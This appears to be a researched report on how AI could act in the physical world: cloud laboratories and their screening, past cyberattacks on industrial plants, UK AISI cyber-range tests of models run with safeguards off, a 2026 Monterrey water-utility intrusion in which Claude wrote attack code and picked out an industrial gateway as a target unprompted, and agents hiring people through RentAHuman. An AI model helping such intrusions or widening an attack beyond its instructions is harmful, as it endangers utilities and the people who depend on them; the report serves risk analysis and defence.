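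The experiments so far give this idea only limited support. Ginkgo itself built the connection to GPT-5, and its staff fixed problems as they arose. Google's researchers used their own furnace. Nobody in these projects tested whether a laboratory would accept an order from an unknown AI customer, or do work it had reason to refuse. The tasks also suited the machines. Making a glowing protein in standard plates is close to ideal for robots, because they can make thousands of small batches and measure each one with light. Jobs that need unusual equipment, or a person to notice that something looks wrong, would be much harder to order this way.

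Brockmann and colleagues considered the risk that someone might use a cloud laboratory to help develop a chemical or biological weapon. They concluded that the laboratory could help only with development and testing, that the customer would still face serious obstacles afterwards, and that the laboratory would be very unlikely to produce military quantities unnoticed. They also thought customers still needed laboratory experience to design a good experiment and see where it might fail.

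That last obstacle has probably shrunk since they wrote in May 2025. GPT-5 chose sensible ingredients before it had any results and detected unreliable measurements, though people still had to find the cause and fix it. OpenAI acknowledges that better laboratory reasoning may affect biological security, and says it assesses that risk under its own safety framework.

### Screening customers and orders

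Cloud laboratories generally require a customer to give a name, an affiliation and payment details. Setting up a new experiment also requires discussions with staff, who can ask what it is for. An AI agent has no legal identity, so the account has to be in the name of a person or organisation that can be held responsible for it.

Companies that make DNA to order have faced this problem for longer. Many check both the customer and the requested sequence, and biosecurity specialists want cloud laboratories to check materials and experimental plans in a similar way. A plan is harder to judge than a list of materials because the same steps can serve many purposes. Workshops have the same difficulty with parts, since a drawing of a bracket shows its shape but not what the customer will attach to it.

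Governments also use export controls. The Australia Group, which has 43 members including the European Union, keeps common lists of materials, equipment and information that need an export licence. Its members can also require a licence for unlisted items they suspect are meant for a weapons programme. Brockmann and colleagues found that these rules are hard to apply to cloud laboratories. A customer may send instructions to one country and receive data from another without any goods crossing a border, and whether that counts as a controlled export depends heavily on the case.

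Brockmann and colleagues were also worried about the companies that run cloud laboratories. Large, established firms usually know the rules well, but start-ups often have few staff to handle compliance and may never have heard from the authorities. Brockmann and colleagues warned that limited screening might not stop a determined customer. They recommended that governments write guidance for cloud laboratories and contact them directly, since there are so few that officials could probably visit them all.

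## What past cyberattacks did to industrial equipment

An intruder who seizes control of equipment through a network doesn't need the owner's consent, as a cloud laboratory's customer does. People have attacked industrial plants this way since at least 2009, before AI models could help them. These attacks are the best evidence of what an intruder can do to machinery remotely.

The table covers the best-known cases up to the end of 2025, so it leaves out the 2026 attacks on US water systems and a UK power plant.

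| Target | Physical effect | How long it lasted | Known preparation | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz uranium plant, Iran, 2009–10 | About 1,000 centrifuges broke, probably because of the attack | Some machines stood idle for months, but production continued | Several years | Staff replaced broken machines |
| Three power companies, Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 customers lost power | Up to six hours | Months inside the networks | Staff restored power by hand |
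| Substation in Kyiv, Ukraine, December 2016 | Part of the city lost power | Just over an hour | Unclear | Staff restored power by hand |
| Petro Rabigh refinery, Saudi Arabia, June and August 2017 | The safety system shut down part of the plant twice | More than a week the second time | Probably over a year | Investigators found the intruders after the second shutdown |
| Colonial Pipeline, United States, May 2021 | The operator stopped the flow of fuel | About five days | None aimed at the pipeline's controls | The operator restarted the pipeline |
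| Heating company in Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | More than 600 homes or apartment buildings lost heat and hot water | Up to two days | Unclear | The company restored service |
| Dam at Bremanger, Norway, April 2025 | An open valve released 500 litres of water a second | Four hours | Unclear | Operators noticed and stopped the flow |
| More than 30 wind and solar farms, Poland, December 2025 | The grid operator lost remote control of them | Unclear | Reconnaissance inside the sites' networks | The farms kept generating throughout |
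| Large heat and power plant, Poland, same day | None | – | Long-term infiltration | Security software blocked the attack |
| Smaller heat and power plant, Poland, same day | A steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped | A short outage | 11 days inside the network | Staff restored the equipment |

There are no reports that anyone died in these attacks.

### Disruption and damage

An attack can disrupt equipment, making it stop or misbehave until somebody regains control, or damage it so that it needs repair or replacement. Most of the effects in the table are disruption. Only the attack on Natanz seems to have broken the machines that did a plant's main work.

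Disruption is easier because operators need to be able to stop their equipment. Their control screens let them open breakers and halt turbines for maintenance and in emergencies, and anyone who takes over those screens can do the same. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* reports that in 2015 intruders opened breakers at three regional power companies in Ukraine within half an hour of one another. But they had broken in months earlier, according to eWeek, and CISA thinks they had probably studied the networks extensively.

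Intruders can stop industrial equipment without reaching its controls. In May 2021 criminals attacked the office computers of Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast. They used ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. There was no sign that they had reached the pipeline's controls, but the company shut it down as a precaution and didn't restart it for about five days. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and many petrol stations in the south-east ran out. This attack on office computers had a larger physical effect than most of the attacks on control systems.

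Damaging a machine is harder because an attacker has to push it beyond its design limits, usually despite equipment meant to prevent this. The attacker has to know how much strain the machine can take, which protections will activate and what the staff will notice. Much of that knowledge applies to only one plant.

The attackers who cut power in Kyiv in 2016 may have tried and failed to damage grid equipment. SecurityWeek's *Russian Hackers Behind Ukraine Power Outage May Have Sought More Damage* describes a reassessment by Joe Slowik of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company. Slowik thinks they wanted to disable the devices that protect the grid from surges, so that equipment would suffer lasting damage when staff turned the power back on. The resulting outage could have lasted months. But the attackers had made errors in their code, the protective devices kept working, and the attack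 reached fewer control systems than they intended. Slowik adds that other safeguards might have prevented the damage anyway. He inferred the plan from the software the attackers left behind, so it remains a theory.

The attack in Saudi Arabia came closer to a disaster. E&E News identifies the target as Petro Rabigh, a huge refinery and petrochemical complex on the Red Sea. The intruders got into its safety system. According to the US Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they wanted the refinery to be able to run dangerously while everything looked normal. Instead, their software caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down on two occasions. (This comes from an indictment, which no court has tested.)

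The intruders had tailored their software to the exact model of safety controller at the plant. McMillan's *Hack at Saudi Petrochemical Plant Compromised a Safety Shut-Off System* reports an analyst's estimate that planning began more than a year before. The attack only caused the safety system to shut the plant down, as such systems do when something may be wrong. But investigators concluded that the intruders also had access to the ordinary controls, so they could have caused an emergency and interfered with the equipment meant to contain it. The investigator who reportedly led the response said that the worst case was a release of toxic gas or an explosion. According to sources who spoke to E&E News, the intruders hadn't meant to set anything off in August. They apparently wanted to keep their access for later.

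Attackers have had more success damaging the computers that control machines. In Poland they wrecked devices that connected the wind and solar farms to the grid operator, so the operator could no longer control the farms remotely. The farms went on producing electricity, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team. In Ukraine in 2015 the attackers erased data and disabled communications equipment at substations to slow the recovery. Customers had their power back that evening, but two months later all three companies were still running under constraints. This kind of damage is easy to overlook when the power is on, but it leaves a utility less able to deal with the next fault.

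### How much Stuxnet destroyed

Stuxnet, a malicious program that attacked the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the usual example of software destroying machinery. The plant has thousands of centrifuges, which are tall cylinders that spin faster than the speed of sound. Aanonsen (2025), in *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, describes Stuxnet as mainly the work of the United States and Israel, which spent several years on planning and simulations. The program changed the speed of the centrifuges until some of them shook apart. Meanwhile, the control room displayed normal readings that Stuxnet had recorded weeks earlier, and the plant's managers blamed the damage on human error.

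The usual estimate of the damage, about 1,000 centrifuges, comes from Albright, Brannan and Walrond's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), which drew on quarterly reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectors. Warrick's *Iran Nuclear Facility Recovers From Cyberattack* describes how IAEA cameras at the plant's doors filmed workers carrying out crate after crate of broken equipment, and cites two diplomats who put the number of machines at 900 to 1,000.

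The cameras couldn't show why the machines had failed. Iran told the inspectors that the machines had been idle and needed refurbishing. Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a reasonable explanation but couldn't rule out a bad batch of parts, and they had no confirmation that the plant used the equipment that Stuxnet targeted. These centrifuges also failed often in normal operation. Officials close to the IAEA put the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year, so a plant with 9,000 machines might lose up to about 450 in six months. Iran removed the 1,000 over roughly that period, which suggests that some of them would have failed anyway.

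Because the centrifuges failed often, the plant's designers had made them easy to replace, which also helped the plant recover. Output of enriched uranium rose between November 2009 and February 2010, then held steady for months. But it was well below what the centrifuges should have produced, and the plant was using more raw material for each kilogram of product. In August 2010, six groups of 164 centrifuges each were still out of action.

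Albright's institute later concluded, as quoted in the Iran Times, that the limited damage suggests destroying centrifuges this way may be harder than people think. It also noted that Iran might have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges, so the loss of 1,000 would have been about 7 or 8% of all it could build. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, calls the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" and argues that the attack may even have benefited Iran in the end.

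Stuxnet's timing and design make it likely that it broke many centrifuges. Although its makers had years to prepare and apparently knew things about the plant's equipment that the inspectors didn't, they destroyed at most about a tenth of the machines, and the plant kept producing.

### Why most of the outages were short

Staff ended Ukraine's 2015 power cuts by switching from computer control to manual mode and restoring the substations on site, according to *Power grid cyberattack in Ukraine (2015)* from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016), from SANS and E-ISAC, reports that 30 substations at one of the companies were off for three hours. It rates the impact on the country's power system as low because the cut affected a small share of customers for a short time, though the companies themselves would probably have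 called it critical.

LMU (2026), a set of university notes on the attack, calls manual operation critical to the quick recovery and warns that fully automated systems without it may stay down longer. The Ukrainian companies had equipment that could be operated manually and staff who could operate it.

The staff of the smaller Polish plant also responded quickly. The intruders stopped the turbine before dawn on 29 December and locked the operators out of its controllers. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports that staff began restoring systems about two hours later. They started at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruders were still active in the network, according to The Hacker News (2026). The staff didn't know they were under attack and thought a contractor had made a mistake. The plant heats the homes of 50,000 people, and none of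 them lost heat.

Physical limits can contain an attack even when nobody reacts. On 7 April 2025, hackers opened a valve at the Norwegian dam and released 500 litres of water a second for four hours before anyone stopped it, according to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025). The total was 7.2 million litres. Water Power Magazine reports that the flow stayed well below flood capacity, so it did no damage. The dam mainly serves a fish farm. A valve left open unnoticed for four hours could have been dangerous at a fuller reservoir above a town.

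Spare parts matter most when an attack damages equipment. Iran replaced its centrifuges within months, despite sanctions, because it was making them in large numbers. Slowik's estimate that damage in Kyiv could have kept equipment out of service for months assumes the grid company would have had to repair or replace it first.

Uncertainty can make an outage longer. The Petro Rabigh plant shut down in moments but stayed down for more than a week, because its engineers didn't know who had broken in, whether an employee was involved, or whether the intruders had left behind something that would activate later. Colonial's managers faced similar uncertainty. These two cases produced the longest complete stoppages in the table. In both, a safety system or the owner stopped the equipment, and the owner then needed time to trust it again.

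Attackers struck more than 30 sites in Poland, including wind and solar farms, on one day during snow and severe cold. If the farms had stopped, the country might have run short of repair crews. A Polish minister said the country had come "very close" to a blackout for almost 500,000 people, but CERT Polska reported that electricity production continued and that the attack on a large heat plant, which serves nearly that many customers, failed.

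Scholars disagree about whether such attacks are inherently weak. Aanonsen describes Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that attackers must trade speed, intensity and control against one another, which leaves most operations too slow, too mild or too unreliable to be of much use. The cases fit this argument well, since Stuxnet was well controlled but took years, and the Kyiv attack was ambitious but didn't work properly. Jason Healey replies that the effects look small because governments haven't yet been willing to risk more, and that attackers can hit many systems at once and do so repeatedly.

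The cases can't settle this, because an attacker who holds back may cause as little harm as one who can't do more. The intruders at Petro Rabigh could have done much more than they did. Maschmeyer and Healey were also writing about human attackers, who need months or years to learn how an unfamiliar plant works. If attackers could learn this much faster, the trade-off would be less severe, but the staff, the manual switches and the size of the valve would stay the same.

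### Oldsmar and other errors in the record

On 5 February 2021 an employee at the waterworks in Oldsmar, a small Florida city, saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, or lye, jump from 100 to 11,000 parts per million. Waterworks add a little lye to make water less acidic, but at high concentrations it causes burns. The employee changed the setting back at once. Three days later the sheriff, the mayor and the city manager held a press conference, and newspapers around the world reported that a hacker had tried to poison a town. According to ProPublica, the mayor told the city council, "We were breached, there's no question."

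Two years later, the FBI told reporters that it could not confirm that a targeted intrusion caused the incident, according to CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?*. Al Braithwaite, the city manager at the time, called it a "non-event" and said that the FBI had found no evidence of outside access. He also said that the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it himself by banging on his keyboard. The FBI's own statement doesn't go that far. WaterISAC, the water industry's security group, had suggested early on that somebody might have meant to type 110 and failed to delete two zeros.

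By then, US officials had spent two years citing Oldsmar as a reason for new spending and new rules. The rules may have been justified, since the investigation had uncovered real weaknesses regardless of who changed the setting, as WaterISAC's head of cyber defence pointed out. But the case doesn't show that an outsider can poison a water supply. Even if there was a hacker, the water would have gone to holding tanks first, and the sheriff told reporters that a second chemical check would have caught the problem, according to PBS.

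Mistaking an attack for an accident may be more common than the reverse, though it is inherently hard to count. When Petro Rabigh's safety system first shut down part of the plant, in June 2017, the manufacturer's specialists examined the controller in their laboratory, found nothing very unusual and let the plant restart. The intruders stayed for two more months. The managers at Natanz blamed human error, and the staff of the smaller Polish plant blamed a contractor. In all three cases an ordinary explanation was plausible, because industrial equipment often fails without being attacked.

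Secrecy also limits what is publicly known about these attacks. The first public analysis of the Saudi attack called the victim only a "critical infrastructure organization", and the US indictment still described it as a foreign refinery. A Saudi financial news site had reported a "brief outage". E&E News based its account on non-public documents and mostly anonymous sources. Aanonsen similarly complains that the history of Stuxnet relies on "opaque and selectively available sources". Even in Ukraine in 2015, where the government was unusually open, the US investigators relied on interviews and couldn't independently review the technical evidence.

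Some attackers, by contrast, want publicity. A video of the Norwegian dam's control panel, marked with the name of a pro-Russian group, appeared online on the day of the attack. Militarnyi's *Russian Hackers Attack Hydroelectric Power Plant in Poland* describes a recording in which pro-Russian hackers stopped the generator at a small plant they had attacked three months earlier. Groups like these choose what to film, and they have no reason to publish failed attempts or to mention that a dam mainly supplies a fish farm. Intruders who prefer to stay hidden may be more capable, but they publish nothing.

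Reports disagree about how many homes lost heat in the Lviv attack. Ukraine's security service said that the attack cut off heating and hot water for more than 600 households, according to The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter*. But CyberScoop cites a Dragos report that more than 600 apartment buildings lost heat for two days. That could mean many times more homes, since one building may contain dozens of households. Dragos had received information about the attack from a branch of the same security service, so one of the figures may be a slip. The affected part of the city has about 100,000 residents, so either figure is possible.

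The Polish case shows that errors persist even when investigators publish a clear account. According to the headline of Softprom's *NETSCOUT* (2026), a news item that promotes a security company, the attack cut off heat for 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), the investigation the news item was based on, found that customers' heat supply was not interrupted. Security companies often have the best information about these attacks, but they also sell protection against them, so alarming accounts help their sales.

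The attack on that plant nearly went unnoticed. The plant had reported its outage for information only, and CERT Polska investigated because it happened on the same day as the other attacks. The intruders had tried to erase their traces, and investigators could reconstruct the attack only because logs survived on one old router. CERT Polska now wants companies to report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which is more than EU law requires.

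## AI in attacks on industrial networks: tests and first cases

The attackers behind Stuxnet and the Ukrainian power cuts needed months or years to prepare, but a capable AI model might learn how an unfamiliar plant works in hours or days. Researchers have tested this on simulated networks, and in 2026 investigators published some of the first detailed accounts of intruders using AI against real industrial targets.

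### Cooling Tower

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a UK government body, tests the hacking skills of AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack does no harm. One range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. A larger one, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's office network. Both require a model to combine different skills over a long series of actions, so a model that has most of the skills can still get stuck early.

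*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. When each model could use 10 million tokens (the fragments of text a model reads and writes), the average on the office range rose from 1.7 steps for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The models did much worse on Cooling Tower, where the most recent ones averaged 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps and the best attempt completed three.

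Models got further when they could use more tokens. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the office range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. An attacker can get this improvement without extra skill by paying to run the model for longer.

That April 2026 evaluation mainly covered Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model. It was the first model to complete the office range, but it couldn't complete Cooling Tower. AISI cautioned that the model wasn't necessarily bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck on the range's ordinary IT sections. In May, AISI reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a newer version of the model had completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

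| Models | Cooling Tower (industrial, 7 steps) | The Last Ones (office network, 32 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Released by February 2026 | At most 3 steps | At most 22 steps |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Not completed | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Newer Mythos Preview, May 2026 | Completed in 3 of 10 attempts | Completed in 6 of 10 attempts |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's reliability, since three successes could plausibly mean a true success rate between about 10% and 60%. Still, no model released by February had got halfway through the industrial attack, and three months later one model could complete it.

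The ranges were easier to attack than most real networks. AISI gave the models initial access, so they didn't have to break in from outside. Nobody was defending the networks, and the models weren't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

Some simple arithmetic suggests how much this matters. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of its attempts and can try five times. If the attempts are independent and failure costs nothing, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Now suppose that half of all failed attempts alert the staff, who then lock the attacker out for good. (That figure is invented.) After each attempt, the chance that the model has failed but can try again is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. Its chance of success within five attempts is then

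0.3 × (1 + 0.35 + 0.35² + 0.35³ + 0.35⁴) ≈ 0.46

So the same model succeeds 46% of the time instead of 83%. The rate would be even lower if staff also noticed some of the attempts that were about to succeed.

A test network without defenders is more realistic for industry than it sounds. At the smaller Polish heat plant, intruders went unnoticed for days, and a small waterworks may have nobody watching its network at all. Even for such a plant, the test range leaves out the operator who notices the water level and switches the pumps to manual.

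### Zero Energy

By May 2026, AISI was running out of tests that were hard enough. It estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In February, it estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend by a wide margin. They succeeded on nearly every attempt at the longest tasks, which take an expert up to 12 hours, so the tests could no longer measure the models' limits.

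AISI spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the range follows many best practices for defending a network. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for the models to find.

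On 1 December 2026 AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer.

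AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network, and that an error in setting up the range gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. This foothold makes the test weaker evidence that the model could get into a well-protected company from outside, but it seems to matter less for what the model can do once it is inside.

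According to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026), Zero Energy simulates the IT network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Despite its name, it doesn't simulate a power station, so the result doesn't show how well the models would handle pumps, turbines or the computers that control them.

Attacks on ordinary IT matter to industry indirectly, because many plants are reachable through an office network. Colonial Pipeline stopped pumping fuel after an attack that never reached its controls. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT part of Cooling Tower, but by December other models could take over a much better-protected IT network. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the NCSC responded to the results by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

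### The water utility in Monterrey

A real intrusion had already come close to crossing from an office network into a plant. In January 2026, a still unidentified intruder broke into the office network of the public water and drainage utility that serves the Monterrey area in Mexico. The break-in was part of a larger campaign that ran from December 2025 to February 2026 and also hit 11 Mexican government organisations, according to Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*.

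In late February, Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's files. Gambit asked Dragos to help with the part that concerned the utility. Dragos examined more than 350 items, mostly malicious scripts that AI had written.

Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes how the intruder divided the work between two companies' models. Anthropic's Claude helped plan the intrusion and wrote the attack software, improving it as parts failed. OpenAI's GPT models analysed the stolen data and wrote up the results in Spanish.

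The intruder asked Claude to survey the utility's office network. It found a server connecting that network to the industrial network. Claude had not been told to look for industrial equipment, but it identified the server's function, classified it as a valuable target and researched ways to get in. It then tried to get past the server's login and failed. Dragos found no evidence that the intruder had reached the industrial network, so there is no sign that the attack moved any pumps or valves.

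The intruder had previously shown no interest in industrial systems and no real knowledge of them. Claude supplied the idea of targeting them and the background knowledge within hours of the intruder entering the office network. Dragos thinks people working by hand would normally take considerably longer to map a network and identify such a target. It also estimates that the AI cut the time needed to develop attack software from days or weeks to hours. But the techniques were well known and publicly documented, and Dragos concluded that current models add no new ways of attacking industrial equipment.

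This evidence is unusually good because it comes from the intruder's own files. Accounts of most earlier attacks rely on what the victims noticed or were willing to publish. The time savings are less certain, because Dragos compared the intrusion with its general experience, not with a similar attacker who had no AI. Dragos also sells the kind of monitoring it advises owners to install. It has less to gain from its other conclusion, that public discussion has sometimes exaggerated what AI can do to infrastructure.

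An ordinary login stopped this attack, but relying on that result for long would be risky. The intrusion took place three months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and models have improved a great deal since then. For water utilities, the more immediate problem may be the number of possible attackers. WaterISAC warns in *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* that AI lets people with no industrial expertise target equipment they would previously have overlooked.

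### Scripts aimed at American controllers

Seven months later, the US government reported in *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, 2026) that unidentified attackers were using AI-generated scripts directly against a widely used family of industrial controllers. The attackers were looking for controllers that owners had left open to the internet or protected badly. The main targets were in manufacturing, energy, water, chemicals, food and commercial buildings.

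The agencies think the attackers were probably studying particular sites and preparing to disrupt them later. Their advisory lists damaged equipment and injured workers among the possible consequences, but it doesn't report that the scripts had caused any of them. They write that AI had "dramatically" reduced the expertise and time needed to produce working attack software for industrial systems. They state as fact that AI generated the scripts, but don't explain in the main text how they know.

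In *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026), Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, said that this activity was the first half of an operation to cause physical effects, and that "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". He is probably right about stopping a machine, since anyone who can command a controller can usually switch off whatever it runs. His claim is less convincing about breaking one, because the attackers in Kyiv in 2016 had finished their preparations and still seem to have failed to break the equipment.

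Proctor also pointed out that most owners of exposed controllers don't know about the exposure, because an outside supplier set up the connection. An attacker with a good scanning service may therefore know more about a small utility's connections than the utility does.

### Water systems and a power plant

In early August 2026, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 US states reported intrusions, which officials suspected were the work of Iranian hackers. In some towns the hackers changed the water pressure, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution (Sabin, 2026, *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*). Utilities often issue such notices after a loss of pressure, even when no one has found contamination, because dirty water can then seep into the pipes.

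Later that month the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. Other journalists repeated the account, including Stan (2026) in *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. The public doesn't know what kind of plant it was, which devices the hackers reached, or whether the plant stayed shut because of damage or as a precaution.

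British officials said the breach didn't threaten the wider grid, according to Ynet's *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* (2026). The government also told the BBC that the breach didn't threaten the country's energy system as a whole, in a report quoted in Slashdot's *Iran-linked Cyberattackers Shut Down a UK Power Plant for Four Days* (2026).

There is little evidence that AI caused the boil-water notices and the shutdown, although Sabin's article appeared under the heading "AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities". US officials said that attackers were using an AI-generated script against a type of device that had played a key role in the attacks on water systems, but this doesn't establish that the people who changed the water pressure had used the script. The evidence is weaker still for the British plant. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told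 Sabin that he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the American and British attacks, so the inference that AI was used in Britain depends on both that judgment and the unproven use of the script in the American attacks.

| Case | Physical effect | Evidence that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|
| Monterrey water utility, January 2026 | None known | Strong: investigators have the intruder's files |
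| Scripts aimed at US controllers, August 2026 | None reported | US agencies state it without explaining how they know |
| US water systems, summer 2026 | Changes in pressure in some towns | Indirect: AI-generated scripts target the same kind of device |
| UK power plant, July 2026 | Four-day shutdown | None public, apart from a possible link to the American attacks |

The case with the largest physical effect has the weakest evidence that AI was involved, and the best evidence comes from the case with no physical effect. People successfully attacked exposed controllers long before they had capable AI models, so a successful attack doesn't by itself suggest that AI helped.

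A later investigation supports Mueller's view that the attacks are related. Unit 42's *The Evolution of CyberAv3ngers Water and Wastewater Systems Targeting* (2026), published on 30 November by the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes a single group's campaign against water, wastewater and energy organisations in both countries. The group, CyberAv3ngers, used to deface operators' screens and has since moved on to manipulating safety controls. It depends on controllers that can be reached directly from the internet. Even if this group was behind all the attacks, it would still be unclear whether AI wrote any of the software it used.

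### Speed, expertise and autonomy

Both the tests and the field reports indicate that AI reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs. A model compromised a test range in less than a day, typically for under $200, after specialists had spent five months building and securing it. In Monterrey, an intruder with no industrial background got as far as the login of an industrial gateway. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of attacks, but unlikely to change what attackers want. CISA takes a similar view of AI agents that carry out attacks, according to Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT* (2026).

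Speed is a particular problem for industry because plants are slow to fix their software. An office can often install an urgent update within days, but a plant may have to wait until it can safely stop the machine that the software runs. Patrick Miller argues in the Ampyx Cyber article that owners should concentrate on taking such equipment off the internet, which they can do on their own schedule.

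The evidence conflicts on autonomy. Models completed entire attacks on AISI's ranges without human help, but Dragos wrote that it hadn't seen attackers use AI to compromise and disrupt industrial sites autonomously. In Monterrey, a person directed Claude throughout.

Part of the explanation is that the ranges had no defenders, and that AISI gave the models access to the network or, in Zero Energy, accidentally left them a foothold. Timing probably matters too, since the Monterrey intrusion came four months before any model completed Cooling Tower. AISI also tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI hadn't yet released, with its safeguards off, while attackers usually have to use public models or weaker ones they can run themselves.

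Autonomous attacks could also be happening without investigators recognising them. Claude used well-known techniques in Monterrey, so without the recovered files Dragos might have mistaken the intrusion for a human's work. This is a reason for caution about the lack of reported cases, but it isn't evidence that such attacks have happened.

The gap between tests and practice seems to have narrowed by the end of 2026, at least outside industry. In early November, officials warned that AI was rapidly uncovering software flaws, but experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, on 24 November, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). People had attacked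 organisations in several sectors with AI agents designed for testing a network's defences, and the agents exploited no new weaknesses.

The NCSC also expects AI-powered attacks on the UK's critical infrastructure within two years (NCSC, *Cyber chief*, 2026). An attack could fit this forecast and still have no physical effect, like the one in Monterrey.

In all of these cases, people chose to attack. AISI's researchers told the models to break into the ranges and gave them the means to do it. Claude came closest to choosing its own target when it focused on the industrial server in Monterrey, but it was carrying out a survey for someone who had already broken in. The cases are therefore evidence of how much AI can help a person who wants to attack a plant. They provide little evidence of how likely a model is to start such an attack without being told to, although it would need the same skills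 to do so.

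## People who carry out physical tasks for AI agents

An AI agent can describe a job that involves walking, carrying or looking, and offer a person money to do it. This reverses the roles in the attacks of 2026, in which people gave the orders and AI models did part of the work. Freelance websites already handled these steps for human customers, so this route needs very little new technology.

### How an agent hires someone

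RentAHuman is a website that opened in February 2026 to let AI agents hire people. One early job was to check whether a shop address existed, according to JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026). An agent connects to the site through a programming interface, then either searches profiles by skill, place and price or posts the job and waits for people to apply. The post explains what to do, where to do it and what proof to send back, which for the shop might be a photo of its front. The worker uploads the proof, and the agent or its owner compares it with the request. RentAHuman holds the payment in escrow until the customer approves the work.

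To hire a person, an agent needs money, an account and a request that sounds reasonable to a stranger. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) points out that on ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, somebody first has to give the agent a payment card or login details. The agent can then use the person's senses as well as their hands. In Krook's example, it asks a courier whether some food smells bad before the delivery goes ahead.

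Checking the work is the weakest step. In a control loop, one device acts and a separate sensor measures the result. When an AI agent hires a person, the worker both does the task and supplies the evidence, and gets paid only if the evidence looks right. A photo of a shopfront may be old or show a different street. A receipt shows that somebody bought paint, and a photo shows that the wall is now blue, but neither shows whether anyone sanded the wall first.

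Customers try to make up for this by asking for more proof. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) examined 779 tasks advertised at the end of May 2026, all but one of them on RentAHuman. About 37% asked for photos, 27% for video and 31% for something that identified the worker, while 19% required work, availability or evidence on several separate occasions. These requirements protect the customer but create extra work that the advertised price doesn't show. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* adds that sites will need a way to authenticate such evidence without intrusive surveillance of workers.

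### RentAHuman since its launch

RentAHuman was built in a day and a half, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. Its founder, the software engineer Alexander Liteplo, said it had 10,000 users within 48 hours, The Decoder reported at the time. The company claimed 539,000 registered workers within two weeks and more than 776,000 by July. In early December its home page advertised over 787,000 profiles, so nearly all the growth came in the first few months. These are the company's own figures, and people can fill in a profile without committing to anything.

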